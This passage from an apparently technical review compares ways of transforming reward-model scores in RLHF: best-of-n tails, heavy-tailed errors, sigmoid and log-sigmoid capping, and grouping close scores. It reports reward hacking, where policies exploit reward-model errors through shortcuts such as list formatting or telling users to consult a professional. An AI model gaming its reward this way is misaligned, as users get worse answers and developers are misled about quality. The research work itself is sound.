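| Source of training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training the reward model only on pairs of excellent responses made it a worse guide for the policy. Adding these pairs to the policy's own pairs led to more favorable evaluations by GPT-4.1 but left the HealthBench score unchanged. The paper's tentative explanation is that the reward model learned superficial features. Each source supplied only about 5,000 pairs, whereas other developers have succeeded with up to 20 million. New information about excellent responses can correct their ranking, which stretching the scores cannot do, but a few thousand preference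 labels may not be enough.

### Whether the highest scores still mean quality

Best-of-n selection ignores the size of the gaps between scores, but it still depends on the top of the scale. With 64 responses, the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of searching further depends on the shape of the reward model's errors.

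Suppose a score is the true quality, which has an upper limit, plus an independent error. A very high score could come from an excellent response with a large error or a poor one with an even larger error. If errors are normally distributed, the larger error is much rarer, so higher scores keep indicating better responses. If errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge ones are less rare, the larger error is almost as likely as the smaller one. Picking the highest-scored response from a large enough set is then no better than picking at random.

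Even normally distributed errors can give bad responses the highest scores if the errors are larger for those responses. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common, with correct answers' scores having a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Above a score of 4, there are about 17 wrong answers for every correct one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* found that wrong answers' scores had larger variance in most settings, and that accuracy sometimes fell as the number of sampled responses grew.

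Such failures were uncommon in the public data that Gui and colleagues analysed, which covered 13 trained reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 pairs of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions were all in programming. In the worst of them, choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

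Gui and colleagues then tested which measures could predict where a limit on n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average quality of the top-scored responses scored 0.98 as a predictor, and ordinary pairwise accuracy scored 0.97. The spread of the top scores scored only 0.36, with an interval that included 0.5. Good rank agreement is therefore usually a sign that the top scores can be trusted, but a wide spread among them is not.

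*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors are also dangerous in policy training. Suppose one response in a million scores 10,000 by mistake. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.006 to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. A policy can therefore get a very high reward while staying close to the starting policy and producing no better responses. With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, weakening the penalty on divergence keeps raising true quality, provided that quality has no upper limit.

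Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign that current reward models need a bound to prevent it. The scores of two open models looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found no extreme scores. Multiplying light-tailed scores by a constant keeps them light-tailed, but stretching them with a sharply curved function may make them heavy-tailed, as happens when normally distributed scores are exponentiated.

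### Flattening the top with a curve

The log-sigmoid transformation replaces a score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a response "good" if people prefer it to the reference, and derive the transformation by seeking a policy that samples like the starting policy with only its good responses kept. This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by the chance that the response is good, σ(r − r_ref). Training with β = 1 multiplies the starting probability by e raised to the reward, so the reward must be the log of that chance. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a multiplier of 0.5, and no response gets more than 1, however high its score.

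*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses σ(r − r_ref) itself as the reward, which also limits how low rewards can go. The two curves therefore give very different rewards to poor responses.

| Rise in r − r_ref | Rise in log-sigmoid reward | Rise in sigmoid reward |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
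| 5 to 6 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The log-sigmoid gives the policy almost full credit for improving a bad response, while the sigmoid gives the most credit for improving an average one. Both give almost no credit for improving a response that already scores very high.

The choice of reference therefore matters. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set it at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for each prompt, estimated from 64 samples. Fu and colleagues use responses from the starting policy, so that training begins where the sigmoid is steepest. They found one reference response per prompt was enough. Without centring, a curve can stop training. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for training video generators, found that a plain sigmoid pushed rewards so close to 0 or 1 that the differences between videos almost vanished. The method instead kept the raw scores and limited the size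 of the advantages.

### Results with capped rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, varying the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. At every level of drift, the log-sigmoid reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward, according to both a prompted judge and a larger reward model. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also relied less on shortcuts that raise the score, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

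Fu and colleagues made a broader comparison using Gemma2-2B. They trained with PPO for one pass over the prompts and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the results with the starting policy.

| Treatment of the reward | Length-adjusted win rate | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% | 1.3 |
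| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The starting policy scored 4.6 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, so training on the raw reward made the policy much worse. Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running average, so they rose with the policy's rewards.

Much of the benefit in this table may come from shrinking all the rewards, not from flattening the top. Rescaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1 is linear at any given moment, but it leaves them at most half as spread out as rescaling to a standard deviation of 1. This is equivalent to at least doubling the penalty, which was very weak in these runs, at 0.005. In a separate test, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. The table has no run with raw rewards and a well-chosen penalty, so the comparison by Wang,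 Nagpal and colleagues at equal drift is fairer.

When Fu and colleagues added a second training pass, the win rate stayed high with the sigmoid but fell with rewards rescaled between 0 and 1. They also compared the reward model's predicted preference for responses over the reference with DeepSeek-V3's judgements. The two agreed fairly well up to a predicted preference of about 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4, and less well above it. This is some direct evidence that the highest scores were the least reliable, though the judge was a language model.

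The sigmoid's benefit also depended on the training method. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make the critic unstable. GRPO has no critic, and the sigmoid helped it less. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B, raw rewards did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly gives developers more time to stop training before quality falls.

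GRPO also undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 3, 4, 5 and 6 above the reference. The sigmoid shrinks the range of their rewards from 3 to 0.04, but after the division the best response still has an advantage of 0.92, compared with 1.34 for raw scores.

### Merging scores that are too close to call

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that reward variance helps only when it separates responses of different quality. For example, a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019 has several correct answers. A Skywork reward model scored one of them −1.3 and another −19.3, below the −18.8 it gave a wrong answer. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer some correct answers to others for no good reason.

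One method scores each response four times with a few of the network's units randomly switched off, to estimate the score's uncertainty. It then groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount and uses each group's rank as the reward. This ties close scores anywhere on the scale, while a cap ties only the scores above it.

The method loses some correct orderings. For the Skywork model, the share of good responses that clearly outscored bad ones fell from 99.2% to 97.4%, while the share of equally good responses that received nearly equal scores rose from 42.4% to 52.5%. For another model, GRM, the first share fell from 97.0% to 82.6% and the second rose from 41.4% to 78.5%.

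In GRPO training with four reward models, grouped rewards did better than raw ones by more than a standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues count no losses, but one run collapsed, which lowered the average mathematics score for that reward model from 51.6 to 33.4. This result is hard to interpret with three runs per setting.

One experiment trained reward models partly on pairs that favoured hedged language regardless of correctness, then compared grouping with clipping the most extreme 20% of rewards. When these pairs made up 10% of the training pairs, clipping worked well. At 20%, clipping severely reduced correctness, while grouping still protected the policy. Clipping limits how much reward any response can earn, but it doesn't remove a wrong preference below that limit.

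### When to widen and when to cap

The best argument for widening the scores is that a policy can learn to produce excellent responses only if the rewards separate them from good ones. If the reward model ranks the three responses in the earlier example correctly, doubling its scores raises the average rating from 4.34 to 4.75. Widening is most useful early in training, when compressed rewards keep the policy close to where it started and most of its responses resemble the reward model's training data.

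Capping has the stronger case once the policy has learned to find the reward model's mistakes. In the same example, a ceiling of 2 ties the top two responses and gives an average rating of 3.81, whichever of them the model scored higher. Without the ceiling, the average is 4.34 if the model orders the pair correctly and 3.45 if it doesn't. The ceiling therefore raises the average rating only if the model orders the pair correctly less than about 40% of the time, or 49% if all the scores are doubled. A cap is justified when the highest scores are systematically wrong rather than just noisy, as when reward rises while quality falls, or when they are large enough to destabilise training.

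A developer can test for this by having people rate a sample of the current policy's highest-scored responses. If ratings still rise with the score, spreading out the top scores can help. If ratings level off or fall above some score, that score is a natural cap. Isotonic regression fitted to these ratings would set the cap automatically, because it assigns responses the same value wherever higher scores stop bringing higher ratings. The developer needs to repeat the test as training moves the policy towards new kinds of response.

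The right curve also depends on how people will sample from the finished policy. Balashankar and colleagues convert rewards to ranks, then choose a transformation that suits the sampling method. If users will keep the best of several responses, an occasional excellent one matters more, which favours spreading out the highest scores. If even the worst of several responses must be acceptable, as when an attacker can try repeatedly for a harmful answer, separating poor responses from adequate ones matters more, and flattening the highest scores does little harm.
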